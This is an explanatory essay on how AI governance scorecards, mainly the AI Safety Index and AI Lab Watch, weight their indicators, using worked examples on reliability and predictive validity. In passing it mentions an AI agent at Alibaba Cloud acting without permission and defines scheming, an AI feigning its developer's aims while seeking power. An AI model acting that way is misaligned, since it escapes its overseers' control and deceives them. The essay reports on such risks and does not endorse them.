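# How AI governance scorecards weight their indicators: predictive validity, evidence quality and universality

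## What weights do in a scorecard, and three grounds for setting them

An AI governance scorecard is a published rating of how well companies or countries manage the risks of artificial intelligence. Its publisher collects evidence on a list of items, scores each one, and combines the scores into a grade or rank. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, rates nine AI companies on 37 items, including watermarking, external testing and whistleblower policy. Each company receives one grade, from a C+ for Anthropic (2.66, where an A is worth 4.0) down to an F for Mistral (0.33). Other scorecards rate governments. In the AI and Democratic Values Index, which Puerta Pereira describes in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a country can earn one point on each of twelve questions about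 its policies and treaties.

Each item in a scorecard has a weight, a number someone chooses to set how much the item counts toward the total. Statisticians call a score built this way a composite indicator, and they debated the weights in university league tables and the United Nations' Human Development Index long before anyone rated AI companies.

### From evidence to one score

An indicator is the smallest unit of a scorecard, a single scored item such as whether a company has an internal audit function. Publishers group indicators into dimensions, such as risk governance; some call these domains, categories or pillars.

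A rater turns evidence (a policy document, a test result, a survey answer) into an indicator score. The scores then need a common scale. A rubric can supply one directly, as in the AI and Democratic Values Index, where a "yes" earns 1, a "partly" 0.5 and a "no" 0. Raw numbers need a formula. A common one subtracts the lowest value in the group and divides by the range, so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for this work, points out that this formula can stretch a narrow range. If nine companies' scores on a safety test run from 91 to 94, the formula converts the 91 to 0 and the 94 to 1.

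The dimension score is a weighted average of the indicator scores:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is an indicator score and each w is a within-dimension weight, the share of the dimension's score that the indicator receives. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The overall score repeats the step one level up, with a weight W for each dimension:

S = W₁D₁ + W₂D₂ + … + WₘDₘ

An indicator's overall weight is its own weight multiplied by the weight of each category above it. If internal audit makes up 25% of risk governance, and risk governance makes up 20% of the total, internal audit has an overall weight of 5%.

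How indicators are grouped affects their weights even when a publisher weights everything equally. The Future of Life Institute averages its six domain scores, so each domain carries one sixth of the grade. Its Safety Frameworks domain has four indicators and its Information Sharing domain has ten. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, which the institute does not require, each Safety Frameworks indicator would carry 1/24 of the grade (about 4.2%) and each Information Sharing indicator 1/60 (about 1.7%). Averaging all 37 indicators directly would give each one 2.7%, but it would raise Information Sharing's share of the grade from 17% to 27%. The OECD makes the general point that equal weights are still weights, and that they can hide the lack of any empirical basis for choosing them.

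### Two companies, two winners

In an invented example, Company A scores 90 on published policy and 20 on security practice, while Company B scores 40 on policy and 70 on security.

| Weight on policy | Weight on practice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 69 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 48 | 58 |

With a weight of w on policy, A's score is 20 + 70w and B's is 70 − 30w. The scores are equal at w = 0.5, and the ranking reverses on either side of it. The companies are the same in every row, and every row is correct. Sensitivity analysis means recomputing scores like this, under other reasonable weights or rules, to see which results change.

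Changing the weights, as long as they stay positive, can reverse the order of two companies only if each outscores the other on at least one indicator. A dispute over weights is therefore about how much of one indicator should make up for a loss on another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, interpret the ratio of two weights as this rate of exchange. If policy has a weight of 0.7 and practice 0.3, a company that loses 3 points on policy must gain 7 on practice to keep the same overall score.

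An average always permits this kind of offsetting. Company A's 69 has a 20 for security practice inside it, and nobody who reads only the total would know. Publishers who find that unacceptable have other rules to choose from:

- The minimum makes the lowest indicator score the total, so A gets 20 and B gets 40 whatever the weights, and one misjudged indicator can decide everything.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, using the weights as exponents, which punishes lopsided profiles: at equal weights A falls to 42 and B to 53.
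- A penalty takes off points, or caps the grade, when any score falls below a floor; with equal weights and 15 points off for any score under 30, A drops to 40 and B keeps its 55.

The United Nations switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 to limit how much a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. In the invented case, the same switch has only a modest effect. The companies tie at a policy weight of about 0.61 instead of 0.5, and at 0.7 Company A still wins, by 57 to 47. A publisher who regards weak security as disqualifying therefore needs a minimum security score or a penalty.

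### Weight and influence

A weight sets how much each point on an indicator adds to the total score. An indicator's influence is how much it moves the final scores or ranks, which also depends on how much the rated bodies differ on that indicator. If all nine companies score 80 on an indicator, it does not separate them, even if it carries half the total weight.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence as the share of the variation in total scores that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were held fixed. Their example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the totals, and teaching and administration split the rest. The dean can rescale the indicators to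 have equal variance, but correlation can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, each explains about 66% of the variation in the total and publications only 23%, so teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications despite their equal weights. (The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.)

This also happens in real indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment was weighted at 11% and income per head at 33%. Paruolo and colleagues estimated that holding enrolment fixed would remove 81% of the variation in scores, while holding income fixed would remove 84%. The indicators were so strongly correlated that the weights were, in their words, "little more than cosmetic".

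The AI Safety Index shows the first problem, unequal spread. Existential Safety and Governance & Accountability each carry a sixth of the grade, but grades run from F to D+ on existential safety and from F to B on governance. Taking the letters at face value, governance can separate two companies' final scores by half a grade point, and existential safety by only about a fifth of a point. Whether that is a fault depends on what the publisher wants. The Future of Life Institute grades against absolute standards, so a domain that nearly every company fails should lower every total, though the same domain would do little to separate companies in a ranking.

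Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, make each indicator's influence match its intended share exactly by multiplying the standardised indicator scores by the inverse of their correlation matrix before applying the weights. This correction will rarely help with AI companies, because nine companies cannot yield an invertible correlation matrix for 37 indicators, or even for the ten in a single large domain. Correcting the weights can also produce a scorecard that no publisher could defend to the bodies it rates. When Paruolo and colleagues solved for the weights that would deliver the declared importance in five indices, four of the solutions included negative weights, meaning that a better result on some indicator would lower the total.

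### Weights set by the list of indicators

Leaving an indicator out of a scorecard gives it a weight of zero and increases the relative weight of the rest. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights (the numerical parameters of an AI model, which a thief could copy and run) because they rarely disclose it. The institute looks instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises from 2023. The companies averaged about half the available points overall, but only 17% on securing model weights. That low score must partly reflect silence rather than neglect, since the study relied on public disclosure. The institute's reason for the omission is honest,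 but leaving the subject out may still skew the scorecard, because most companies would do badly on it.

Duplication, by contrast, increases the weight of what an indicator measures. If an indicator has weight w and the publisher adds two more that measure the same thing, each also with weight w, that thing has a total weight of 3w. In a dimension with equal weights, the added indicators also reduce the weight of the others. For example, each indicator in a dimension of four has a weight of 25%. If the publisher splits one into three, those three make up half of the six indicators and have a combined weight of 50%, three times that of any remaining indicator.

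Deciding whether indicators measure the same thing is harder than calculating their weights. Three of the four governance indicators in the AI Safety Index concern whistleblowing: how public the policy is, how good it is, and whether staff feel able to report concerns. Equal weights would give whistleblowing 75% of the domain and leave 25% for the company's legal structure and mandate. This is not necessarily triple counting, because a company's policy and culture can differ. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a difference that a single indicator would have hidden. The OECD advises treating a high correlation between two indicators as a reason to examine them more closely, not as proof that one is redundant.

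### Three grounds for a weight

Suppose a publisher wants to defend giving one indicator 30% and another 5%. Three kinds of reason are available, and each favours different indicators.

Predictive validity is how well a score or indicator forecasts a later outcome it is meant to bear on, such as a security breach or a broken promise. Safety culture, meaning whether staff report problems and whether managers want to hear about them, is a plausible candidate for a high weight on this ground. The evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, cite several meta-analyses in calling safety climate, employees' shared sense of how seriously their employer takes safety, "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". One of those meta-analyses, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety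 climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Part of the link therefore runs from accidents to attitudes, and a forecaster should discount it accordingly. Applying findings about workplace injuries to the release of a dangerous AI model is a further leap. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from industrial disasters for AI, rejects the idea that elements of a safety culture have predictable effects on risk at all. There is a decent case for giving safety culture some predictive weight, but no good basis for a precise figure.

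Outsiders can see little of a company's risk culture, so an indicator for it is weak on evidence quality, which is how far a score rests on public, checkable and repeatable evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated risk culture from the safety documents of twelve companies, and eight of them scored 10% or lower. Anthropic got 50% partly for a written promise of regular information-security training, and xAI got 50% for writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors judge whether a company's culture leads staff to look for hidden faults before those faults cause an incident. That would measure risk culture much more directly, but it requires access that a scorecard's publisher normally lacks.

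A signed pledge has the opposite profile. Anyone can check in a minute whether a company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and two raters will agree. The indicator therefore has high reliability, meaning that nearly all the variation in its scores reflects real differences rather than scoring error. But it can't predict differences in follow-through among companies that have all signed. All the companies in the study by Wang and colleagues had made the White House commitments, yet OpenAI scored 83% on follow-through while the average was about half. Signatories might still be more diligent than companies that refused to sign, but the study was not designed to compare the two groups.

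The third ground, universality, is how far an indicator applies to every rated body with the same meaning. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark fits this ground well because every company on the list has a flagship model and the tests are the same for all of them. But it is a weaker predictor of harm. The Future of Life Institute itself advises treating benchmark results as a floor, since they miss wrongful deaths, self-harm and much else that happens once people use a model.

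Indicators about published safety frameworks are less universal. Until recently, publishing one was mostly voluntary in the United States, while Chinese companies work under binding national rules, so a missing framework can mean different things in the two countries. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a different objection from Mistral, which lets customers download its models and add the safety controls they need. Mistral says the index penalises open-source developers. One indicator covers protections that stop customers from training the safeguards out of a model, and a developer that gives its model away can do little to score well on it. But being unable to meet an indicator doesn't make it inapplicable. If anyone can remove the safeguards, the risk exists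 whatever the business model, and a low score may be accurate. Mistral's objection is stronger for indicators that assume the developer runs the model itself and so give no credit for controls that customers add.

### Why the grounds conflict

A company's internal practices are often the best predictors of its conduct, but outsiders can most easily check what it chooses to publish. Publishing takes little effort, so once an indicator rewards a signature or a policy page, careful and careless companies can both supply one, and the indicator becomes less useful for telling them apart. Universal indicators can also be too vague, because wording loose enough to fit a Chinese cloud provider, a French open-weight developer and an American laboratory may no longer identify any particular practice.

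A publisher who cares most about checkable evidence could reasonably put 0.7 on published policy, which ranks the invented company A first, while one who cares most about forecasting breaches could reasonably put 0.6 on security practice, which ranks B first. The OECD cautions that weighting by data quality can favour readily available data and penalise what is hard to measure, which in AI governance means favouring documents. But a heavy weight on a badly measured indicator multiplies its errors along with its signal.

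Outcome data could partly settle how to weight indicators, and corporate governance researchers have used such data to test their ratings. But someone must first decide which outcome is worth predicting.

### Weights that express values

A publisher may also give an indicator weight because what it measures matters in itself. For example, someone who thinks people have a right to privacy will want user privacy in the score even if privacy practices don't help predict accidents. The Future of Life Institute has a separate domain for existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability, because it considers such planning a pressing need that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Correlations cannot confirm or refute this judgement about importance.

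Once a publisher has chosen an outcome, how well an indicator predicts it is a matter of fact. The OECD's claim that "weights are essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them, therefore seems too strong for weights based on prediction. The reason for a weight also determines what should change it. If a publisher gives whistleblower policy 20% because it is supposed to predict honest disclosure, a good study that finds no link should lower that figure. The same study would be no reason to lower a weight that the publisher set because it believes employees deserve protection.

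Common procedures do not separate the two. In budget allocation, publishers give each expert 100 tokens to distribute among the indicators, with more for the important ones. An expert may put 30 tokens on security practice because they think it predicts breaches, because they trust the evidence for it, or because they care more about stolen models than about orderly paperwork, and the allocation does not record which. The OECD puts the method's limit at 10 to 12 indicators, because experts struggle to keep the whole allocation in mind when there are more.

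## The AI Safety Index: experts weigh the indicators themselves

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each expert reads the evidence for a whole domain, decides privately which indicators matter most, and gives each company one letter grade. This process leaves no record of the weights or the reasons for them, whereas budget allocation records at least the weights.

The July 2026 edition is the Future of Life Institute's fourth since 2024. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside academics and advocates volunteered to grade the companies on it. The institute hopes that comparable grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve.

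### From evidence sheet to grade

For each domain, staff prepare a sheet that defines every indicator, usually explains why it matters, and sets out what they found about each company. They borrow the indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain from the non-profit SaferAI. Entries range from a single word, such as "Signed", to long columns. On tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's entry lists five kinds of test, one involving eleven specialists, while DeepSeek's reads "Not Mentioned". Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents. The Future of Life Institute assumes that official reports are truthful, because it cannot verify them, and calls this a significant limitation.

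A reviewer then gives each company a single grade for the domain, using a short description of each letter. In Governance & Accountability, for example, a B means defined roles with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, and a D means vague roles and few channels for reporting problems. The institute does not ask reviewers to score each indicator, and it sets no fixed weights within a domain. Reviewers can use an optional comment box to explain how they weighted the indicators.

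Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages the grades it receives for each domain, then weights the six domains equally, regardless of how many indicators each contains.

### Weights that nobody outside can see

Suppose a company earns an A for the openness of its whistleblowing policy, another A for the policy's quality, a C for its legal structure and a D for how it treats staff who speak up. A reviewer who weights the four equally gives it 2.75, a B-. A reviewer who puts 70% on the treatment of staff and 10% on each of the others gives it 1.7, a C-. The company's average is a C, and no outsider could tell from that grade that the two reviewers agreed about every fact. If someone with the first reviewer's priorities replaced the second, the company's grade would rise to a B- even though the company had changed nothing.

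Six of the eight reviewers for the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), returned for the July 2026 edition, and one new reviewer joined them. DeepSeek and Z.ai each fell from a D to an F on governance, although the 2026 sheets list no whistleblowing case, leak or dispute over non-disclosure agreements at either company. The panel may have become stricter, put more weight on the lack of a published policy, or seen something else in the evidence. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

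Confidentiality also prevents anyone from estimating how reliable the grades are, because that would require knowing how much reviewers disagreed. The published comments show that they sometimes disagreed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

A single reviewer can weight the same indicator differently for different companies. The Military Use of AI indicator applies to all nine companies, and xAI has said it will supply armed forces "without ideological constraints". Yet the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which they criticised over its Pentagon contracts and a reported link to a strike on a school. Comments are optional, so reviewers may have counted military work against other companies without saying so.

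The indicator for the quality of whistleblowing policies shows what outsiders could check if the index published more detail. Staff publish scores out of 10 on 29 items, in five groups. Their overall figures, 5.7 for Anthropic and 5.4 for OpenAI, match an equal average of the five groups. Averaging the 29 items directly gives 5.9 and 5.8, so most of Anthropic's lead comes from the grouping. Anthropic does best on the provisions specific to AI, a group that has only four items but counts as much as each of the others. Outsiders can't check how much the result counts toward the governance grade, because each reviewer decides that.

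### Recomputing the top three

The weights between domains are public, so readers can test them. The institute's scale converts an A to 4.0 points, an A- to 3.7, a B+ to 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current Harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Safety Frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) |
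| Existential Safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) |
| Governance & Accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) |
| Information Sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) |
| Average of the letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Existential Safety counted twice | 2.37 | 1.99 | 1.81 |
| Published score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Counting Existential Safety twice lowers all three companies' scores but leaves their order unchanged. The order could hardly change, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on Risk Assessment, but both have a C+ there, so the gap must be small. With the other five domains weighted equally, Risk Assessment would need more than half of the total weight for OpenAI to finish first.

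The recomputed averages are all lower than the published scores, probably because of rounding. The institute averages the reviewers' grades as numbers but publishes only a letter for each domain. It seems to round its overall grades down, since 2.66 appears as a C+, though a B- starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 appears as an F, though a D- starts at 0.7. If it rounds the domain grades the same way, a D+ could stand for anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7, and an F for anything below 0.7. Rounding cannot affect the order of the top three. Doubling the weight of Existential Safety changes the published scores to about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 to 2.2 for OpenAI and 1.9 for Google DeepMind, across all the values that the Existential Safety letters allow.

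Further down the table, the decimals lost in the letter grades change the ranking. The letters alone average 0.68 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.57 for Z.ai, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead, 0.88 to 0.87. A gap of 0.01 is too small to support any claim about which company is safer. OpenAI's apparent fall since the winter, from 2.31 to 2.28, also means little. It turned a C+ into a C in the table, though the report's text still gives the company a C+.

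### The case for discretion

The Future of Life Institute leaves the weights open so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. This has an advantage over a fixed formula, which gives a signed commitment the same credit whether or not the company acts on it. Reviewers gave companies without a published safety framework a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. They credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission. Discretion also lets a panel respond to events that the list of indicators did not anticipate, such as companies weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

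Hidden weights should also make box-ticking less attractive. A company that knew a published policy counted for a quarter of a domain's score could work out whether publishing one was worth the effort. This protection is only partial, because the Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can improve its future score "with relatively modest effort". Much of that advice is to publish particular documents.

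The institute admits an "inherent tension" between letting experts choose weights and keeping their judgements consistent, and says that the experts' backgrounds shape those judgements. Axios noted that several of the panel's members share significant concerns about advanced AI. When reviewers set the weights, a concern most of them share can lead them to give an indicator more weight without having to justify it. Sharing a concern does not make the reviewers wrong, and anyone who knows the subject well will have views on it.

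The institute also concedes that its focus on practices it can observe may undervalue safety culture. Reviewers could in principle correct for this by giving culture most of the governance grade, but only as far as they have evidence about it. The sheet on reporting culture includes in its description of good practice an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% say they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the company entries contain no such survey. They consist mostly of lawsuits, dismissals, leaks and disputes over gagging clauses, which reveal more about failures that became public than about daily life inside a company. The same sheet contains a rare numerical instruction, to count evidence from the past 24 months twice as heavily as older cases to reward reform.

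Reviewers could still weigh the indicators as they see fit, then write down roughly what percentage each one counted for after grading. If the institute published the average and spread of these weights without naming reviewers, outsiders could test the results and would no longer mistake a change of panel for a change in the companies.

### Chinese law and unanswered surveys

The index also relies on experts' discretion for universality. The Future of Life Institute says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or the draft laws and government standards common in China. Its briefing on Chinese regulation covers five kinds of instrument: binding national rules, local regulations, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. One security standard for generative AI is officially voluntary,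 but regulators refer to it when they enforce binding rules, so companies have strong reasons to comply.

The briefing sets no grading thresholds, so each reviewer decides how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. On incident reporting, the sheets give all three Chinese companies the same entry, a summary of their legal duty to remove unlawful content and notify the authorities. That may help reviewers compare them with American companies, but not with one another. Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek an F, although neither has published a framework and both work under the same national rules. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud, like Z.ai, with having dedicated safety teams. The rules also do not cover everything the index measures. The briefing found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the most serious risks from advanced models, and all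 three companies failed Risk Assessment.

Another indicator records whether companies reported to a voluntary G7 scheme. The sheet lists "No Submission" for Meta, xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies, with a note that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. A publisher with fixed weights would have to decide whether to drop the indicator for the Chinese companies or give them zero. In the Index, individual reviewers make that choice, and the Index does not publish their decisions.

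How much companies disclose varies as much as the law does. In April 2026 the institute sent all nine companies a survey of about 35 questions on matters they rarely make public, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for the winter edition.

Answering the survey can make a large difference to a company's score. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but it scored 5.6 out of 10 for policy quality, close to Anthropic's score, because it had described its policy in the survey. DeepSeek scored zero, which staff enter when they have no information. The scores of companies that do not answer therefore reflect their lack of response as well as the quality of any policy they may have.

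### Credit for joining the institute's own projects

Answering the survey is also an indicator, under Information Sharing. A company that declines can therefore be marked down both for declining and because reviewers have less evidence about it. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions but still counts as having submitted a response.

The sheet gives no reason for including this indicator, though it gives one for nearly all the others. The institute's public statements suggest a possible reason. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release for the institute, Cumming (2025) described the five responses to the winter survey as "a win for transparency". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that taking part "shows that they care". In its winter edition, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey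 to improve their scores. Meta's Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+ after it did so, while xAI's fell from C to D after it stopped completing the survey. Other evidence also changed, including Meta's public statements about AI risk, so the survey may explain little of the movement in either grade.

Another indicator in the same domain is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The institute launched the initiative, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release on its website, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call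 for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it the organiser. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed the statement. The indicator's definition mentions a broad coalition of signatories but not the institute's role.

The Future of Life Institute does give a reason for this indicator. It says an endorsement publicly commits the signatory to restraint at the highest level of capability, especially when it comes from a company's leaders. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, four to six employees had signed, none from the corporate leadership, and the sheet lists no signatories at the other five companies. Zhang's signature also appears as evidence under a separate indicator on how openly leaders discuss extreme risks.

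If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, the difference between an A and an F on one of them would move the overall score by 0.07. That is trivial for Anthropic but could decide the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores differ by 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Full marks on both indicators rather than none would be worth 0.13. Reviewers may have ignored both indicators, but the institute cannot show this while the weights are confidential, so Z.ai's fifth place could depend on its cooperation with the organisation that publishes the ranking.

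Both indicators are easy to check, and any company could satisfy them. Their weakness is predictive validity, because nobody has shown that companies that answer this survey or sign this statement go on to behave more safely. Reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety even though its chief executive signed the statement. A company might also oppose a ban and still have strong internal controls. The institute may value support for a ban for its own sake, but then the indicator measures agreement with the institute's policy position. Its scoring would be easier to defend if it used survey answers only as evidence for other indicators and gave credit for any public commitment to restraint, whoever drafted it.

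## AI Lab Watch: importance weighed against what outsiders can check

Zach Stein-Perlman published the weights for his scorecard, AI Lab Watch, and the rule behind them, whereas the Future of Life Institute leaves the weights to its reviewers' private judgement. AI Lab Watch rated companies building the most advanced AI on what they were doing about extreme risks. Stein-Perlman (2024) called the project unincorporated, unfunded and "just me" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. He launched the site on 30 April 2024, rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

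On the rebuilt site, AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman weighted criteria (his word for indicators) "by how important they currently are for safety and how much signal" they give. Signal is close to evidence quality. He combined importance and signal into one number. As with an expert's tokens in budget allocation, the number does not show the reasons behind it. He described both the scores and the weights as "largely judgment calls".

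### From the 2024 categories to the 2025 weights

AI Lab Watch's 2024 categories included risk assessment, deployment, training, security, internal governance, scalable alignment (controlling AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors) and alignment program (a company's own safety research). Readers soon argued about the weights within these categories. A commenter posting as Dan H calculated that whistleblower policies made up about 30% of internal governance and avoiding non-disparagement agreements about 20%, while companies got no credit for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

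Dan H also complained that the scorecard triple-counted some safety research. In the "training" category, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on supervising highly capable AI as for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same research was likely to earn credit again under both "scalable alignment" and "alignment program", and the company did not have to use it on the models it sold. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and said he disagreed on some facts, but did not list them. A year later, his scorecard had a single category for safety research.

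The deployment criteria had a universality problem similar to the one Mistral complained about to Axios in 2026. They allowed a developer to release its model weights if it had named a risk-assessment result that would make it stop. But they also called for identity checks on customers and enforcement against misuse, which a developer can't impose consistently once anyone can download the model. One commenter proposed giving credit for a credible plan to introduce such measures when models become powerful enough to need them. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed but thought fixing them would not change any company's score.

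In the 2025 version he rated companies on preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm", which is close to what the commenter wanted. But the category covers only models that customers use through the developer's own service, so a company that gives its weights away can still earn little credit in it.

The scores below date from 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek |
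|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 0–1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 0–28% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0–28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0–1% |
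| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 1–5% |

Risk assessment and safety research together have 41% of the weight but account for nearly four fifths of Anthropic's total score. Scheming, misuse and security have 45% of the weight but account for less than a tenth of that score, because even the leader scores close to zero on two of them and only 12% on the third. Companies differ most in the categories where they publish material such as test results and research papers.

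What counts as "important for safety" also depends on which danger a publisher has in mind. Dan H thought the 2024 criteria were fixated on rogue AI and wanted the publisher to admit it. The rebuilt version kept much of that emphasis. It gave 21% of the weight to scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developer's aims while working to gain power. A publisher more worried about engineered pandemics could reasonably move some of that weight to misuse prevention. Nobody can yet settle the disagreement by checking which category better predicts a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened.

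### Google's security

Two days after the launch, Dan H objected that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting assets. Elsewhere, Dan H wrote that the site's security scores seemed backward. Stein-Perlman shared the impression about Google but replied that it was hard to capture the quality of security "with objective criteria based on public information", and asked for criteria that would show what Google did well. Dan H gave the example that Google uses physical login keys, which other companies don't do reliably, but was unsure what a good checklist would look like.

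Neither of them offered data on break-ins, and intruders also have more ways into a large company. But if the two were right, the scorecard misranked companies on something its author considered important, and he could not have fixed that by reading the public documents more carefully.

An indicator for whether a company has a security policy would not have helped much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists measures against the theft of model weights as a common element of the policies of twelve companies, including every company in the table except DeepSeek. The indicator might separate DeepSeek from the rest, but it couldn't show whether Google protects its models better than Anthropic does.

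A company's score depends on the standard applied as well as the evidence. An earlier review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which compared companies' policies with best practice, called Microsoft's security controls "excellent", though it recommended stronger protection for model weights, such as requiring several people to authorise access. In July 2025, Microsoft scored 0% for security on AI Lab Watch. Both ratings could be fair, because Stein-Perlman was by then applying a much higher standard. His category covered preparations to protect model weights and code from even top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

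Raising the security standard made the lack of evidence matter less. Outsiders may not know whether Google's everyday defences are good or very good, but they can look for signs that a company is preparing for an attack by a major intelligence agency. Stein-Perlman concluded in a June 2025 headline in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, that "AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights". A company could be preparing in secret, but preparations on that scale would be hard to hide completely.

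Ordinary differences in security also barely show up in scores on the harder test. Google DeepMind now leads on security, but its two-point lead over Anthropic, at a weight of 12%, adds only about a quarter of a point to its total. If the other categories kept their relative weights, security would need roughly four fifths of the total weight for Google DeepMind to overtake Anthropic overall.

Meanwhile, security was becoming more important. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might have biological capabilities that could help extremists make weapons. Their case for safety therefore depended partly on stopping extremists from stealing the models. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that some companies did not even claim to be secure against hacker groups. That was a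 reason to give security more weight, although outsiders could still see little of it.

### How scoring error weakens a good predictor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with something else. For an indicator and an outcome that is itself measured accurately, the attenuation formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

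Each company's score can be modeled as its true value plus a random error. Because the error is unrelated to the outcome, it widens the spread of the scores without changing their covariance with the outcome. Correlation is covariance divided by the standard deviations of both variables, so the wider spread lowers it. If only a quarter of the variance in the scores comes from the true values, the scores' standard deviation is twice that of the true values, and the correlation is half what the true values would give.

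Suppose that a company's actual security practice has a correlation of 0.6 with avoiding later breaches, but outsiders can score it with a reliability of only 0.25. Published policy has a true correlation of just 0.3, but raters can score it with a reliability of 0.95. (The numbers are invented.)

- Security practice: 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.30
- Published policy: 0.3 × √0.95 = 0.29

The true correlation with breaches is twice as strong for practice as for policy, but once outsiders have scored both, practice predicts breaches only about as well as policy. Weighting by true correlation alone would give practice 67% and policy 33%, while weighting by reliability alone would give them 21% and 79%. If the two indicators are uncorrelated and rescaled to the same spread, the best weights for forecasting are proportional to their observed correlations with breaches, which gives practice 51% and policy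 49%.

Together, the two indicators have a correlation of about 0.42 with the outcome, compared with 0.30 for the better one alone. Weak evidence about security is therefore a poor reason to leave it out altogether.

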